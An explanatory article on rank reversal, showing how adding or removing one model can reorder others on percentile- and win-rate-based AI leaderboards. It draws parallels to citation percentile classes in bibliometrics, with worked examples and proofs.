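# Rank reversal in percentile-based leaderboards: how adding a model can change the order of the others

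## What is a percentile score, and what is a rank reversal?

Rank reversal is a change in the order of two competitors that happens only because a third has joined or left the comparison. It can occur in elections, in research evaluation and on AI leaderboards, the public tables that rank AI models by their test results. Some leaderboards score each model relative to the others, for instance by the share of them it beats, so every score depends on the pool, the set of models on the leaderboard at a given time. Adding a model can therefore change the other models' scores and reverse the order of two of them, even though neither has new results. Researchers in bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications and citations, encountered the same problem when they began to score papers by percentile.

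### From a table of results to one order

A leaderboard starts as a table with one row per model and one column per task. One model rarely has the best score in every column. For example, *HELM Lite* (Liang, Mai and colleagues, 2023), which presented a shortened version of Stanford's HELM benchmark, reported that GPT-4 had the best result on legal questions, GPT-4 Turbo on medical exam questions and Palmyra X V3 on translation. Whoever publishes the table has to choose a rule for turning it into a single ranking.

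The obvious rule is to average each model's raw scores. A raw score is a model's own result on a task, such as accuracy, before any comparison with other models. Liang and colleagues granted that such averages are easy to understand and have a meaning in isolation, but rejected them because their tasks used different metrics. Some tasks were scored by the share of exactly correct answers, and translation by overlap with a reference text. An average of the two has no clear unit, and Liang and colleagues called the practice "dubious semantically".

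The difficulty remains even when all tasks use the same metric. If accuracies run from 20% to 90% on one task and from 70% to 75% on another, the first task will decide nearly every comparison of averages. *Beyond Arrow* (2026), a paper on combining several evaluation criteria, makes this point about outlier tasks. It adds that some criteria, such as interpretability, only put models in order, without meaningful differences to average.

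Benchmarks also differ in difficulty. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), an article from the research group Epoch AI, points out that a bad model and an extremely bad one can both score 0% on a hard benchmark, which then gives no information about the gap between them. It models the link between capability and score as an S-curve, flat at the bottom and steep in the middle, so ten points on one benchmark need not represent the same advance as ten points on another.

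A benchmark can avoid comparing raw values on incompatible scales by keeping only the order of the models on each task. *Quo Vadis, Visual In-Context Learning?* (2026), a benchmark of image tasks, averages ranks for this reason.

### Why bibliometrics turned to percentiles

Citation counts have the same defects, but more severely. Bornmann and Williams (2020), in *An Evaluation of Percentile Measures of Citation Impact*, analysed 4.4 million articles from 2000 to 2005. By the end of 2018, the median article had 14 citations, the mean was 31.76, and the most cited article had 67,582. When counts are this skewed, an average can depend heavily on one paper. Donner (2022), in *Drawbacks of Normalization by Percentile Ranks in Citation Impact Studies*, describes the best-known case, which Waltman and colleagues reported in 2012. The University of Göttingen ranked 2nd among universities by mean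 normalised citations, but it would have ranked 219th without one 2008 paper that had received over 16,000 citations by the end of 2010.

Citation rates also differ between fields, and older papers have had longer to collect citations. Bibliometricians therefore score a paper against a reference set, usually papers of the same field, year and document type. Percentiles deal with both problems because they record only a paper's position within its reference set. The Leiden Manifesto, an influential 2015 list of principles for research evaluation, called percentiles the most robust normalisation method.

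Donner objects that percentiles can shrink a gap between 500 and 5,000 citations to one point or less if the two papers are neighbours in the order, and sees nothing undesirable in a paper with 16,000 citations lifting its university's score. This objection probably holds if the indicator is meant to measure total influence, but a measure of typical performance should resist the effect of one extraordinary paper.

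### Percentile rank

A percentile rank is the share of the reference set that an item beats, with a stated rule for ties. The rule matters, and so does the choice whether the item counts as a member of its own reference set. Take a field of five papers, two of which have the same number of citations:

| Paper | Citations | Share of all five below it | Share of all five at or below it | Hazen's rule | Share of the other four it beats, ties as half |
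|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 80% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| B | 9 | 60% | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| C | 4 | 20% | 60% | 40% | 37.5% |
| D | 4 | 20% | 60% | 40% | 37.5% |
| E | 0 | 0% | 20% | 10% | 0% |

Bornmann and Williams recommend the first two versions, which they call CP-EX and CP-IN, because each is an exact percentage of papers. The third uses a rule Hazen proposed in 1914, (*i* − 0.5)/*n*, where *i* is the paper's rank counted from the bottom and *n* is the number of papers. Tied papers share their mean rank. The third version is always halfway between the first two. The last column leaves each paper out of its own reference set.

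These choices visibly affect scores in small sets. Paper A is the best of the five but gets only 80% in the first version. Leydesdorff and Bornmann (2011), in *Integrated Impact Indicators (I3) compared with Impact Factors (IFs)*, had the same problem with sets of ten, where the top paper beats nine out of ten and so reaches only the 90th percentile. They added 0.9 to the count, which raises the top paper to the 99th percentile. This mattered to them because they then sorted papers into percentile classes, which are bands such as the top 1% whose members all receive the same weight.

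### Mean win rate, average rank and Borda count

Leaderboards mostly use the version in the last column, under other names. The *mean win rate* is the share of other models that a model beats on a task, averaged over tasks. The *average rank* is the model's place on each task, with 1 for the best, averaged over tasks. The *Borda count* is a voting rule that gives a candidate one point each time a voter ranks it above a rival. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to leaderboards by treating the models as candidates and the tasks as voters.

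These three scores always put the models in the same order if every model has a result on every task and a tie counts as half a win. To prove this, let *M* be the number of models. On one task, a given model beats *L* rivals, ties with *T* and loses to *H*, so *L* + *T* + *H* = *M* − 1.

- Its Borda points on the task are *L* + *T*/2.
- Its win rate is the same number divided by the number of rivals: (*L* + *T*/2)/(*M* − 1).
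- Its rank, if tied models share the mean of their places, is 1 + *H* + *T*/2.

Since *L* + *T*/2 equals (*M* − 1) − (*H* + *T*/2), the win rate on the task is 1 − (rank − 1)/(*M* − 1). Averaging over tasks gives

mean win rate = 1 − (average rank − 1)/(number of models − 1).

A lower average rank therefore always means a higher mean win rate. The Borda count is the mean win rate multiplied by the number of tasks and by *M* − 1. Averaging Hazen's percentile over tasks gives the same order, because that percentile is also a fixed linear function of the rank.

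Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025) give the formula in the appendix of *fev-bench*, a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks. They prefer win rates to ranks because a win rate stays between 0 and 1 however many models take part. *CLewR* (2026), a paper on machine translation, multiplies the same formula by 100 and calls the result a normalised Borda score. It uses this score to put average ranks from comparisons of different sizes on one scale.

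Both conditions matter. Rules for ties vary. Shchur and colleagues count a tie as half a win, while Gordienko and colleagues count it as a full win and include the model among its own rivals. HELM Lite's definition requires "a better score", so, read literally, it gives no credit for a tie. Suppose four models compete on two tasks. On the first, Y wins and the other three tie. On the second, X comes first and Y third. Y has 3 + 1 = 4 points under any of the rules. X has 3 points if ties earn nothing, 4 if they earn half a win and 5 if they earn a full win, so X can finish behind Y, level with it or ahead.

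Missing results can distort a ranking more. *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023) gives the example of a model with win rates of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 on three datasets, and a rival with 0.8 on each. The first model averages 0.6 and ranks below the rival, but if its developer leaves out the third dataset, it averages 0.9 and ranks above it.

Donner's more basic objection is that averaging percentile ranks is meaningless because ranks are ordinal data, which record which item is ahead but not by how much. This objection only partly applies to the mean win rate, which counts pairwise wins. Shchur and colleagues interpret it as the probability that a model beats a randomly chosen rival on a randomly chosen task. That probability is meaningful, but it still ignores the size of each win.

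### How the two fields correspond

A scientist or journal corresponds to a model, a paper to a model's result on one task, a field to a task, and a citation count to a raw score. Leydesdorff and Bornmann, for example, compared two information science journals, *JASIST* with 375 papers and *MIS Quarterly* with 66. They gave each paper a percentile among the papers of 65 journals in the field, then added up the percentiles for each journal. A leaderboard that uses win rates likewise scores each result against the other results on that task, then combines the scores for each model.

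The two cases differ mainly in their reference sets. On a leaderboard, each task has its own reference set, and every model contributes exactly one result to it. An author's papers may share a reference set and so be ranked against one another. A new model normally enters the reference set of every task at once, whereas a new paper enters only that of its own field, or of a few fields if the database files it under several.

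Journals also differ in how many papers they publish, so in bibliometrics adding percentiles can give a different order than averaging them. *MIS Quarterly* had a higher mean percentile than *JASIST* (84.57 against 55.50) but a lower sum (5,581 against 20,811). On a complete leaderboard, all models have the same number of results, so adding and averaging give the same order.

The two cases also differ in the size of the set being compared. In Bornmann and Williams's data, the median combination of field and year had about 4,564 papers. Adding one paper to a set that size can shift a percentile rank by at most roughly 0.02 points, while adding one model to a pool of 21 can shift a win rate on a task by up to 4.8 points.

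### Rank reversal

A rank reversal on a leaderboard is a change in the order of two models caused only by adding or removing a third. The two models' raw scores, the tasks and the scoring rule all stay the same. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) describes the stability that a reversal violates: a model's rank among the others should not depend on whether the leaderboard includes another family of models. A model that drops from fourth place to fifth because a new model enters above it has not undergone a reversal, since its order relative to every earlier model is unchanged.

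A change in score alone is not a rank reversal either. Any pool-relative score, meaning one computed from the current pool, can change when the pool changes, but the order usually stays the same. Shchur and colleagues published their results both with and without Moirai-2.0, one of their 21 models. Without it, Chronos-Bolt's win rate rose from 67.0% to 68.1%. The two figures imply that Chronos-Bolt had won only about 46% of its comparisons with Moirai-2.0, well below its average, so removing that opponent raised its win rate. The leading model, Chronos-2, fell from 91.4% to 91.3%. The eleven models listed in both versions stayed in the same order. Their skill scores, which measure the reduction in error against one fixed baseline model, did not change.

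Larger shifts occur in ratings estimated from pairwise wins and losses. *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (2025) presents a benchmark built on debates between models. Adding one new model to it raised DeepSeek V3's rating from 1963.0 to 1981.0. This is a rank reversal only if the change made DeepSeek V3 swap places with another of the earlier models.

An order can also change for reasons unrelated to the pool. The forecasting models TiRex and TimesFM-2.5 are so close on fev-bench that Shchur and colleagues name no clear winner between them and say that a different selection of tasks could put either one in second place. In their point-forecast results, TiRex leads by 77.0% to 76.1% on all 100 tasks, while TimesFM-2.5 leads by 73.0% to 72.8% on a smaller set of 20. Both comparisons use the same pool of 21 models, so the switch comes from the choice of tasks and is not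 a rank reversal. New test questions or a rerun with different random seeds can swap two close models in the same way.

That kind of uncertainty requires confidence intervals. A rank reversal involves no sampling, so anyone with the complete table of raw scores can test for one exactly by deleting a model's row, reapplying the scoring rule and checking whether the remaining models change order.

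## How can one new model reverse the order of two others?

When a new model is added, each existing model gains one win on every task where it beats the new model. Two existing models can gain different numbers of wins, so the lower-ranked one can overtake the other even though its own results haven't changed. This can happen on a leaderboard with only five tasks.

### A reversal on five tasks

Model A is better than model B on the first three tasks and worse on the last two. Then model C joins the leaderboard.

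| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Mean raw score | Mean win rate before C | Mean win rate after C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 90 | 90 | 50 | 50 | 74 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 60 | 60 | 60 | 80 | 80 | 68 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| C | 40 | 40 | 40 | 65 | 65 | 50 | – | 0.2 |

With only two models, a win rate is the share of tasks won, so A leads B by 0.6 to 0.4. After C joins, each model has two rivals on every task. A beats both on tasks 1 to 3 and neither on tasks 4 and 5, so its win rate is still (1 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 0)/5 = 0.6. B beats only C on tasks 1 to 3 and both rivals on tasks 4 and 5, so its win rate rises to (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1)/5 = 0.7, which puts it first.

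The mean raw scores of A and B remain 74 and 68, so a leaderboard sorted by raw means would still rank A first. C also scores lower than B on every task.

Adding C raised A's wins from 3 to 6 and B's from 2 to 7, which put B ahead. Both models beat C on tasks 1 to 3, but only B beat it on tasks 4 and 5, where B scored 80, C scored 65 and A scored 50.

### The in-between rule

This observation holds in general, and the proof takes one task at a time. Assume for now that no two models tie. C can then stand in four places relative to A and B:

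- C is below both. Each gains a win, so A's lead over B does not change.
- C is above both. Neither gains a win, so the lead does not change.
- C is between them with A on top. Only A gains a win, and A's lead grows by one.
- C is between them with B on top. Only B gains a win, and A's lead shrinks by one.

Adding up the tasks, and writing ">" for "beats", gives

change in A's lead = (number of tasks with A > C > B) − (number of tasks with B > C > A).

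In the example, C never ranks between A and B where A is the higher of the two, but does so twice where B is higher, so A's lead goes from 1 to −1. The rule covers mean win rate, average rank and Borda count, because all three rank models in the same order on a complete leaderboard. *Cloning in Elections* (2014), a study of how a party can gain by nominating several similar candidates, uses much the same division into cases to prove a theorem about the Borda count.

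If ties count as half a win, a newcomer that ties with one of the two models on a task changes the lead by half as much as one that scores between them. If A and B tie with each other on a task, they gain equally from any newcomer's result on that task.

The effect of one newcomer on A's lead over B does not depend on which other models are present. In a pool of any size, the effects therefore add up:

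Model A's lead over model B in wins is the number of tasks where A beats B minus the number where B beats A, plus a term for each other model. That term is the number of tasks where the other model ranks below A and above B, minus the number where it ranks below B and above A.

So the order in which models arrive makes no difference, and removing a model deletes its term from the sum. In *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda*, Gendler (2024) writes the same lead as a sum of differences in position, one for each voter. The two forms agree because, for example, candidates three places apart on a ballot have two others between them.

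### Which reversals are impossible

A new model can reverse the order of models A and B only if A beats B on some tasks and B beats A on others. If A beats B on every task, A stays ahead in any pool, because a new model that scores between them on a task can only widen A's lead there. A leaderboard with a single task therefore cannot have reversals.

A newcomer that finishes last on every task, or first on every task, cannot cause a reversal because it never falls between two others. To cause one, it must land in the middle of the field on some tasks, which is weak evidence of its overall quality. If C had scored 95 on the first three tasks instead of 40, it would have become the leader with a win rate of 0.8, and B would still have overtaken A, by 0.4 to 0.3. C's scores on those tasks do not affect the order of A and B as long as they stay outside the interval from 60 to 90.

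### How many newcomers a reversal takes

If B beats A on at least one task, adding enough suitably placed models will put B ahead. The most effective new model ranks between A and B on every task that B wins, and above or below both on every task that A wins. If B beats A on *b* tasks and A leads by *s* wins in total, each such model reduces A's lead by *b* wins, so B moves ahead once there are more than *s*/*b* of them. *Cloning in Elections* gives the corresponding minimum for a candidate who only needs to tie with a rival as *s*/*b*, rounded up.

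*Obvious Independence of Clones* (2022), a paper on voting rules that resist such tactics, gives an example with 100 voters. 62 prefer candidate *a* to candidate *b*, so *a* wins by 62 points to 38. Then a third candidate, almost identical to *b*, enters the race, and every voter ranks the newcomer just below *b*. The 38 voters who prefer *b* now rank the newcomer between *b* and *a*, so *b* gains 38 points on *a* and wins by 138 to 124. The paper also proves that such additions can overturn a lead of any size, provided that at least one voter prefers the loser. On a leaderboard, model A could beat model B on 99 tasks out of 100 and still fall behind it after 99 suitably placed models are added.

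This assumes that a score can fall between the two models' scores. On a test of 200 questions, no score lies between 160 and 161 correct answers, so a new model could only tie with one of the two. A tie has half the effect if it counts as half a win.

Most real leaderboards receive models one or a few at a time, so the limit on a single newcomer matters more. One newcomer can reduce A's lead over B by at most one win for each task on which B beats A. Since A must win some tasks to lead, a single newcomer can reduce its lead in average rank by less than one place, and so cannot overturn a lead of a full place.

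Leads are often smaller than that. Sikder and Pillutla (2026), in *What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish*, studied GIFT-Eval, which ranked 128 forecasting entries by their average rank over 97 test configurations. The median gap between neighbours in its top ten was 0.91 places. On fev-bench, TiRex's lead of 0.9 percentage points over TimesFM-2.5 comes to about 18 wins over 100 tasks and 20 rivals. One new model could therefore have reversed their order if TimesFM-2.5 beat TiRex on more than about 18 tasks.

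GIFT-Eval also provides a reversal with published numbers. In September 2026 three new entries arrived from unrelated organisations, and three earlier entries reversed their order completely:

| Entry | Average rank before | Average rank after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| limix_moe | 20.59 | 22.24 | 1.65 |
| CastStar | 20.76 | 22.23 | 1.47 |
| Falcon-Agent | 20.85 | 22.15 | 1.30 |

Lower ranks are better, and three newcomers can raise an entry's average rank by at most 3. The increases imply that the newcomers beat limix_moe in about 55% of comparisons but Falcon-Agent in only 43%. In terms of the in-between rule, limix_moe had led Falcon-Agent by about 25 wins over the 97 configurations. The newcomers then fell between the two about 34 more times with Falcon-Agent on top than with limix_moe on top.

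### Why related models have the largest effect

A slightly weaker version of B is close to the best newcomer for helping B against A. It scores just below B on every task, so it ranks between B and A where B is ahead, and below both where A is ahead. *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* argues that this is the normal case. Developers usually release a new model in several sizes, and because these share their training, the larger one tends to beat the smaller one at everything. A smaller model from the same family had this effect on the top two models of HELM.

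The same paper gives a small numerical example. One model scores 10, 10 and 10 on three tasks, and another scores 12, 12 and 8. The 12-12-8 model has the higher mean and wins two tasks out of three. A third model then arrives with 9, 9 and 9. It falls between the other two only on the last task, where the 10-10-10 model is on top, so it cancels a lead of exactly one win. Both models now have a win rate of 2/3. A second newcomer with the same scores completes the reversal:

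| Pool | Wins of 10, 10, 10 | Wins of 12, 12, 8 | Win rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two models alone | 1 | 2 | 0.33 and 0.67 |
| One model with 9, 9, 9 added | 4 | 4 | 0.67 and 0.67 |
| Two models with 9, 9, 9 added | 7 | 6 | 0.78 and 0.67 |

Each further copy would add three wins to the first column and two to the second. The 12-12-8 model's score can never rise above 0.67, while its rival's approaches 1.

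An example by Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, has the same structure, though they present it as a tie that a fourth model breaks. They use it to illustrate one of the conditions in Arrow's impossibility theorem. Call the models P, Q, R and S. P beats Q on six tasks out of nine, a lead of three wins. R falls between them with Q on top on three tasks, which produces the tie. S does so on the same three tasks and puts Q ahead by three. (The paper gives P a total of 17 wins against 19 for Q, but the rankings it lists yield 16.)

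*Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* (Benavoli, Corani and Mangili, 2015) traces criticism of this effect in average-rank comparisons back to 1966. It describes a researcher who tests a new algorithm alongside several weaker variants of it and one existing competitor. When the new algorithm beats the competitor, every variant that ranks between them adds to the new algorithm's average-rank lead, so a researcher can inflate the result through an ordinary comparison of design choices, without intending to deceive.

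In their most extreme example, two algorithms each win 10 of 20 datasets, with mirror-image scores. Three more algorithms are then added, which all score between the original two on the datasets that the first wins, but never on those that the second wins. The first therefore beats the newcomers 30 more times than the second does. Over 20 datasets, that puts two equally accurate algorithms 1.5 places apart in average rank, which is a significant difference under the usual test for average ranks.

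In *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation*, Ismail-Fawaz, Dempster and colleagues (2023) reversed rankings using published results for time series classifiers on 108 datasets. When they replaced ResNet with STSF, DrCIF overtook InceptionTime in average rank. The swap removed a weaker method of the same type as InceptionTime (deep learning) and added a weaker method of the same type as DrCIF. The researchers also reversed a ranking using artificial classifiers, made by blending a classifier's accuracies with those of a much weaker one. Replacing a weakened TS-CHIEF with a weakened DrCIF moved DrCIF ahead of TS-CHIEF.

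Sikder and Pillutla copied one GIFT-Eval entry at a time and multiplied all the copy's errors by 1.000001, so that it ranked just below the original everywhere. In 42 of 128 cases, adding the copy changed the order of the top ten.

A stronger relative has the opposite effect. Suppose the developer of A in the five-task example releases an improved version that scores one point more on every task. The new version beats both A and B on tasks 1 to 3, and scores between them on tasks 4 and 5. It takes first place with a win rate of 0.8, while the old A drops below B, with a win rate of 0.3 to B's 0.4.

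### Min-max scores

Some scoring rules keep the size of each gap but still depend on the pool. A min-max score sets the worst result on a task to 0 and the best to 1, and places the others in proportion:

min-max score = (raw score − lowest in pool)/(highest in pool − lowest in pool).

*PEJWAK* (Edalatpanah, 2026), a paper on combining several criteria into one score, applies this formula to a choice between eight suppliers. It traces the rank reversals in that example to the normalisation.

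With only A and B, one model scores 1 and the other 0 on every task, so their averages are again 0.6 and 0.4. Adding C lowers the minimum score on tasks 1 to 3 from 60 to 40. B now scores (60 − 40)/(90 − 40) = 0.4 on those tasks instead of 0, while A still scores 1. On tasks 4 and 5, C's 65 lies inside the existing range, so A's and B's scores don't change. A's average remains 0.60 and B's rises to (0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 1 + 1)/5 = 0.64.

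C causes the same reversal as before, but through different tasks. Under win rates, the reversal came entirely from tasks 4 and 5, where C scored between the two models, but under min-max scores it comes entirely from tasks 1 to 3, where C set a new minimum.

The general mechanism becomes clear when one min-max score is subtracted from another. The lowest score in the pool cancels out, which leaves

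A's lead = the average over tasks of (A's raw score − B's raw score)/(range of the task).

A task's effective weight is therefore inversely proportional to its range. All five ranges were 30 before C was added. C widened the range to 50 on the three tasks that A wins, which reduced their weight by 40%, and left the weight of the tasks that B wins unchanged. A new model changes a task's range only if it sets a new highest or lowest score, so a model that stays within the existing range on every task doesn't affect the other models' min-max scores.

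Two of the earlier guarantees still hold under min-max averaging. Adding a model cannot reverse A and B on a single task, and it cannot reverse their averages if A beats B on every task, since changing the weights cannot make a sum of positive gaps negative. But a model that is last on every task can now change the order. If C had scored 30, 30, 30, 45 and 45, it would have been below both models on every task and would not have changed the order of their win rates. Their min-max averages, however, would have become 0.66 for A and 0.70 for B.

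The number of added models also matters less, because once one weak model has set the minimum, more models like it have no further effect. In the 10-10-10 example, adding the first model with 9, 9 and 9 raises the 10-10-10 model's min-max average from 0.33 to 0.56. That is still below its rival's 0.67, and adding more copies will not change it. But a single new model can overturn any lead if the raw scores have no limit, as with some measures of forecasting error. A bad enough result on the tasks A wins reduces the weight of those tasks almost to zero. The effect is limited for accuracy, which cannot fall below 0%.

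Decision analysts found a similar problem in the Analytic Hierarchy Process, a method for weighing options against several criteria. In one version, each option's score on a criterion is its share of the total for all options, so adding an option changes the divisor there too. According to *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP* (2025), Belton and Gear began the systematic study of rank reversal by showing that an added option can reorder the original ones even if it is worse than one of them or nearly identical to it.

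### Z-scores

A z-score is the number of standard deviations a result lies above or below the pool's mean on that task. The standard deviation measures the spread of all the models' results, so any new model can change it. The following figures use the population formula, which divides by the number of models. The sample formula, which divides by one less, would rescale all tasks equally and leave the order unchanged.

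| | Standard deviation before C | Standard deviation after C | Gap between A and B before C | Gap between A and B after C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks 1 to 3, where A leads | 15 | 20.5 | 2.00 | 1.46 |
| Tasks 4 and 5, where B leads | 15 | 12.2 | 2.00 | 2.45 |

The raw gap is 30 points on every task, and the last two columns show that gap divided by the standard deviation. Before C was added, the average z-scores were 0.2 for A and −0.2 for B. With C included, they are about 0.29 and 0.39.

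This time C changes the spread on both groups of tasks. On tasks 1 to 3, its scores are far from the others, which increases the spread and reduces the weight of A's wins. On tasks 4 and 5, its scores are exactly at the mean, which reduces the spread and increases the weight of B's wins. Adding a model to a pool of *M* models increases a task's standard deviation if the new score is more than √(1 + 1/*M*) old standard deviations from the old mean, and reduces it if the score is closer. This threshold is about 1.22 standard deviations for two models and close to 1 for large pools.

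In a large pool, a newcomer can increase the standard deviation far more than it can reduce it. With 21 models, a newcomer exactly at the mean reduces the standard deviation by only 2.3%, whereas an extreme outlier can increase it many times. The main danger on a large leaderboard that uses z-scores is therefore a model with extreme results on some tasks but not on others. If a newcomer changed the spread of every task by the same factor, the order of the other models would stay the same.

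These calculations assume that every model has a result on every task, so that the pool's mean cancels out of each comparison. In *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT*, Knowles (2021) examined a yearly machine translation competition where the mean does not cancel. WMT's organisers converted human ratings into z-scores to correct for strict and lenient raters. Knowles shows that a rating of 50 has a z-score of 0 when the other ratings in its batch are 25, 50 and 75, but 0.39 when they are 0, 25 and 75, and −0.39 when they are 25, 75 and 100. If two translation systems appear in different batches, the one that happens to be rated alongside worse translations therefore gains an advantage.

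The data fit this explanation. In one rating format, nearly every batch contained output from every system, and removing the top-ranked system did not change the order of the rest in any of 21 language pairs. In a newer format, raters saw whole documents and each batch covered only some of the systems. Removing the top-ranked system in this format changed the order of the rest in 17 of 25 language pairs.

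### Is a model in between really irrelevant?

Some theorists would allow a third model to affect the order of two others. Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, sets out an argument for this by the economist Eric Maskin. If a voter places many candidates between two others, this suggests that the voter strongly prefers one of the two, and an election rule may reasonably use that information. Maskin therefore proposes a weaker requirement than full independence from third candidates. The order of two candidates may depend only on how each voter ranks them and how many others each voter places between them. The Borda count meets this requirement.

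The five-task example does not fit this argument well. A and B are 30 points apart on every task, so neither wins by more than the other. C makes B's wins look larger only because its score happens to fall between theirs on two tasks and outside that range on the other three. A large pool of models with scores spread evenly over the scale would measure the gaps better, but real pools contain families of similar models, which fill some gaps and leave others empty. Maskin's argument is more convincing for elections, where a ballot contains only an order. A leaderboard also has the raw scores, although they may not be comparable across tasks.

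The case for z-scores and min-max scores is somewhat better. In the debate over the Analytic Hierarchy Process, Saaty and Vargas argued that a new option may legitimately change the context of a decision. C's score of 40 suggests that models differ more widely on tasks 1 to 3 than the first two results indicated, which makes a 30-point lead there less unusual. This may matter to someone who wants to know how unusual A's results are, but it gives a user who only has to choose between A and B no reason to switch to B.

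## What do percentile classes and their weights add to the problem?

Under mean win rate, a new model that finishes last on every task cannot reverse the order of two others, because it gives both the same number of extra wins. Under percentile classes it can, because every item in a class has the same weight. A small change in the reference set leaves most items' weights unchanged but moves items at the edge of a class into the class above or below. Bibliometricians discovered the consequences in 2011 and 2012, soon after they began adding up such weights.

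### Six classes and two indicators

The scheme at the centre of that debate has six classes:

| Class | Percentile rank | Share of papers | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom 50% | below 50 | 50% | 1 |
| Top 50% | 50 to below 75 | 25% | 2 |
| Top 25% | 75 to below 90 | 15% | 3 |
| Top 10% | 90 to below 95 | 5% | 4 |
| Top 5% | 95 to below 99 | 4% | 5 |
| Top 1% | 99 and above | 1% | 6 |

The classes come from the *Science and Engineering Indicators*, a statistical report that the US National Science Board publishes every two years. Lutz Bornmann and Rüdiger Mutz proposed in 2011 to use them for scoring sets of papers. Leydesdorff, Bornmann and colleagues (2011), in *Turning the tables in citation analysis one more time*, developed the idea into an indicator called R(6), the mean weight of a scientist's papers. For papers drawn at random from the reference set, its expected value, found by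 multiplying each class's share by its weight and adding the results, is

0.5 + 0.5 + 0.45 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.06 = 1.91,

so a scientist with an R(6) of about 1.91 performs at the average level.

Besides avoiding averages of skewed citation counts, they wanted to specify how many papers in the top 5% are worth one in the top 1%, which existing indicators left open. The weights make this ratio explicit, and an evaluator who disagrees can change them. The choice of classes and weights has a large effect. A paper at the 78th percentile counts about twice as much as one at the 39th with a hundred classes weighted 1 to 100, but three times as much with the six classes.

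Leydesdorff and Bornmann then objected to dividing by the number of papers. They argued that impact adds up, as it does when two meteors hit the same planet, and proposed the integrated impact indicator (I3), the sum of the weights. The two indicators can rank journals differently. *JASIST* has the higher I3 and *MIS Quarterly* the higher mean weight, just as with plain percentiles.

The class borders and weights have no theoretical basis. *The use of percentiles and percentile rank classes* (Bornmann, Leydesdorff and Mutz, 2012) describes the common schemes as conventions that work in practice but have no scientific justification. One alternative, from the database Essential Science Indicators, sets the borders at the top 50, 20, 10, 1, 0.1 and 0.01%. Bornmann and Williams mention a later version of I3 that gives a paper in the top 1% a weight of 100. The choice of scheme therefore determines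 where scores can jump and by how much.

### Tied papers change class together

Michael Schreiber, a physicist at Chemnitz University of Technology, noticed odd behaviour when he applied the indicators to the citation records of 26 physicists. Schreiber (2012), in *Inconsistencies of Recently Proposed Citation Impact Indicators and how to Avoid Them*, reproduced it in small constructed examples. The first has 40 papers, and one of the uncited ones receives its first citation:

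| Citations | Papers before | Share with fewer citations | Weight | Papers after | Share with fewer citations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0% | 1 | 19 | 0% | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 50% | 2 | 11 | 47.5% | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 75% | 3 | 6 | 75% | 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 90% | 4 | 2 | 90% | 4 |
| 7 | 2 | 95% | 5 | 2 | 95% | 5 |

Before the change, I3 is 20 + 20 + 18 + 8 + 10 = 76. Afterwards it is 19 + 11 + 18 + 8 + 10 = 66. The group has gained a citation but lost 10 points, because the ten papers that already had one citation now rank above only 47.5% of the set and all drop a class.

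Schreiber did not divide these papers among scientists, but doing so shows how the drop can reverse a ranking. Suppose one scientist wrote the ten papers with one citation and another wrote the six with three. The first scientist leads by 20 to 18, but trails by 10 to 18 once a third person's paper receives its first citation.

The counting rule gives each paper the share of papers with strictly fewer citations, which places a tied group as low as possible. Schreiber pointed out that this is the opposite of giving papers "the benefit of the doubt", which is how Leydesdorff and Bornmann had described their treatment of ties. Placing tied papers as high as possible would fix this example but fail in the mirror-image case. If the set had 21 uncited papers and nine with one citation, all 21 would rise to the second class and I3 would be 96. A third rule, which Pudovkin and Garfield used in 2009,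 gives tied papers their average rank. It fails when the set has 12 uncited papers and 18 with one citation, because one more citation then cuts the combined contribution of these 30 papers from 48 to 30. Any rule that keeps a tied group in a single class will have such a tipping point.

Leydesdorff and Bornmann (2011), in *Percentile Ranks and the Integrated Impact Indicator (I3)*, saw how much a counting rule can matter when they tested a proposal to count each paper among those it equals or beats, so that the best paper always reaches 100%. They applied it to 65 journals in library and information science, using percentiles without classes. *The Scientist*, where 352 of 392 items had no citations, rose from 33rd place to first. With the six classes, it would have come fifth. They regretted departing from plain percentiles and made them the default in their software again.

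### A newcomer reorders three colleagues

Schreiber's second example has four scientists. H has four papers with three citations each, M has four papers with two, and L has seven papers with one. Their own papers serve as the reference set. Then a newcomer, N, adds papers without any citations. Under the original counting rule, the I3 scores of the other three are as follows:

| N's papers | H | M | L | Order |
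|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 4 | 7 | H, L, M |
| 1 uncited | 12 | 8 | 7 | H, M, L |
| 14 uncited | 12 | 8 | 7 | H, M, L |
| 15 uncited | 12 | 8 | 14 | L, H, M |
| 14 uncited, 1 cited once | 12 | 8 | 7 | H, M, L |

N's first paper raises the percentile rank of M's papers from 46.7 to 50 and that of H's from 73.3 to 75. Both sets of papers just reach the next class, and M overtakes L. N's next 13 papers don't change the order of H, M and L. With N's fifteenth, exactly half of the 30 papers are uncited, which doubles the weight of all seven of L's papers and moves L from last place to first. When one of N's papers then receives a citation, L returns to last place. H, M and L publish nothing and gain no citations throughout.

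Schreiber chose the sequence to make the swings as large as possible, and such small sets with so many ties are unusual in research evaluation. The example shows that the formula can produce large swings, but not how often they occur.

### Averaged weights and fractional scoring

Schreiber's first remedy was to average the weights of tied papers instead of their ranks. The evaluator puts tied papers in any order, gives each the weight of its place, and then replaces those weights with their mean. In the 40-paper example, the eleven papers with one citation occupy one place in the bottom class and ten in the class above, so each receives 21/11, or about 1.9. I3 stays at 76 whatever happens to the previously uncited paper. The scientist with ten of these papers still leads, by 19.1 to 18.

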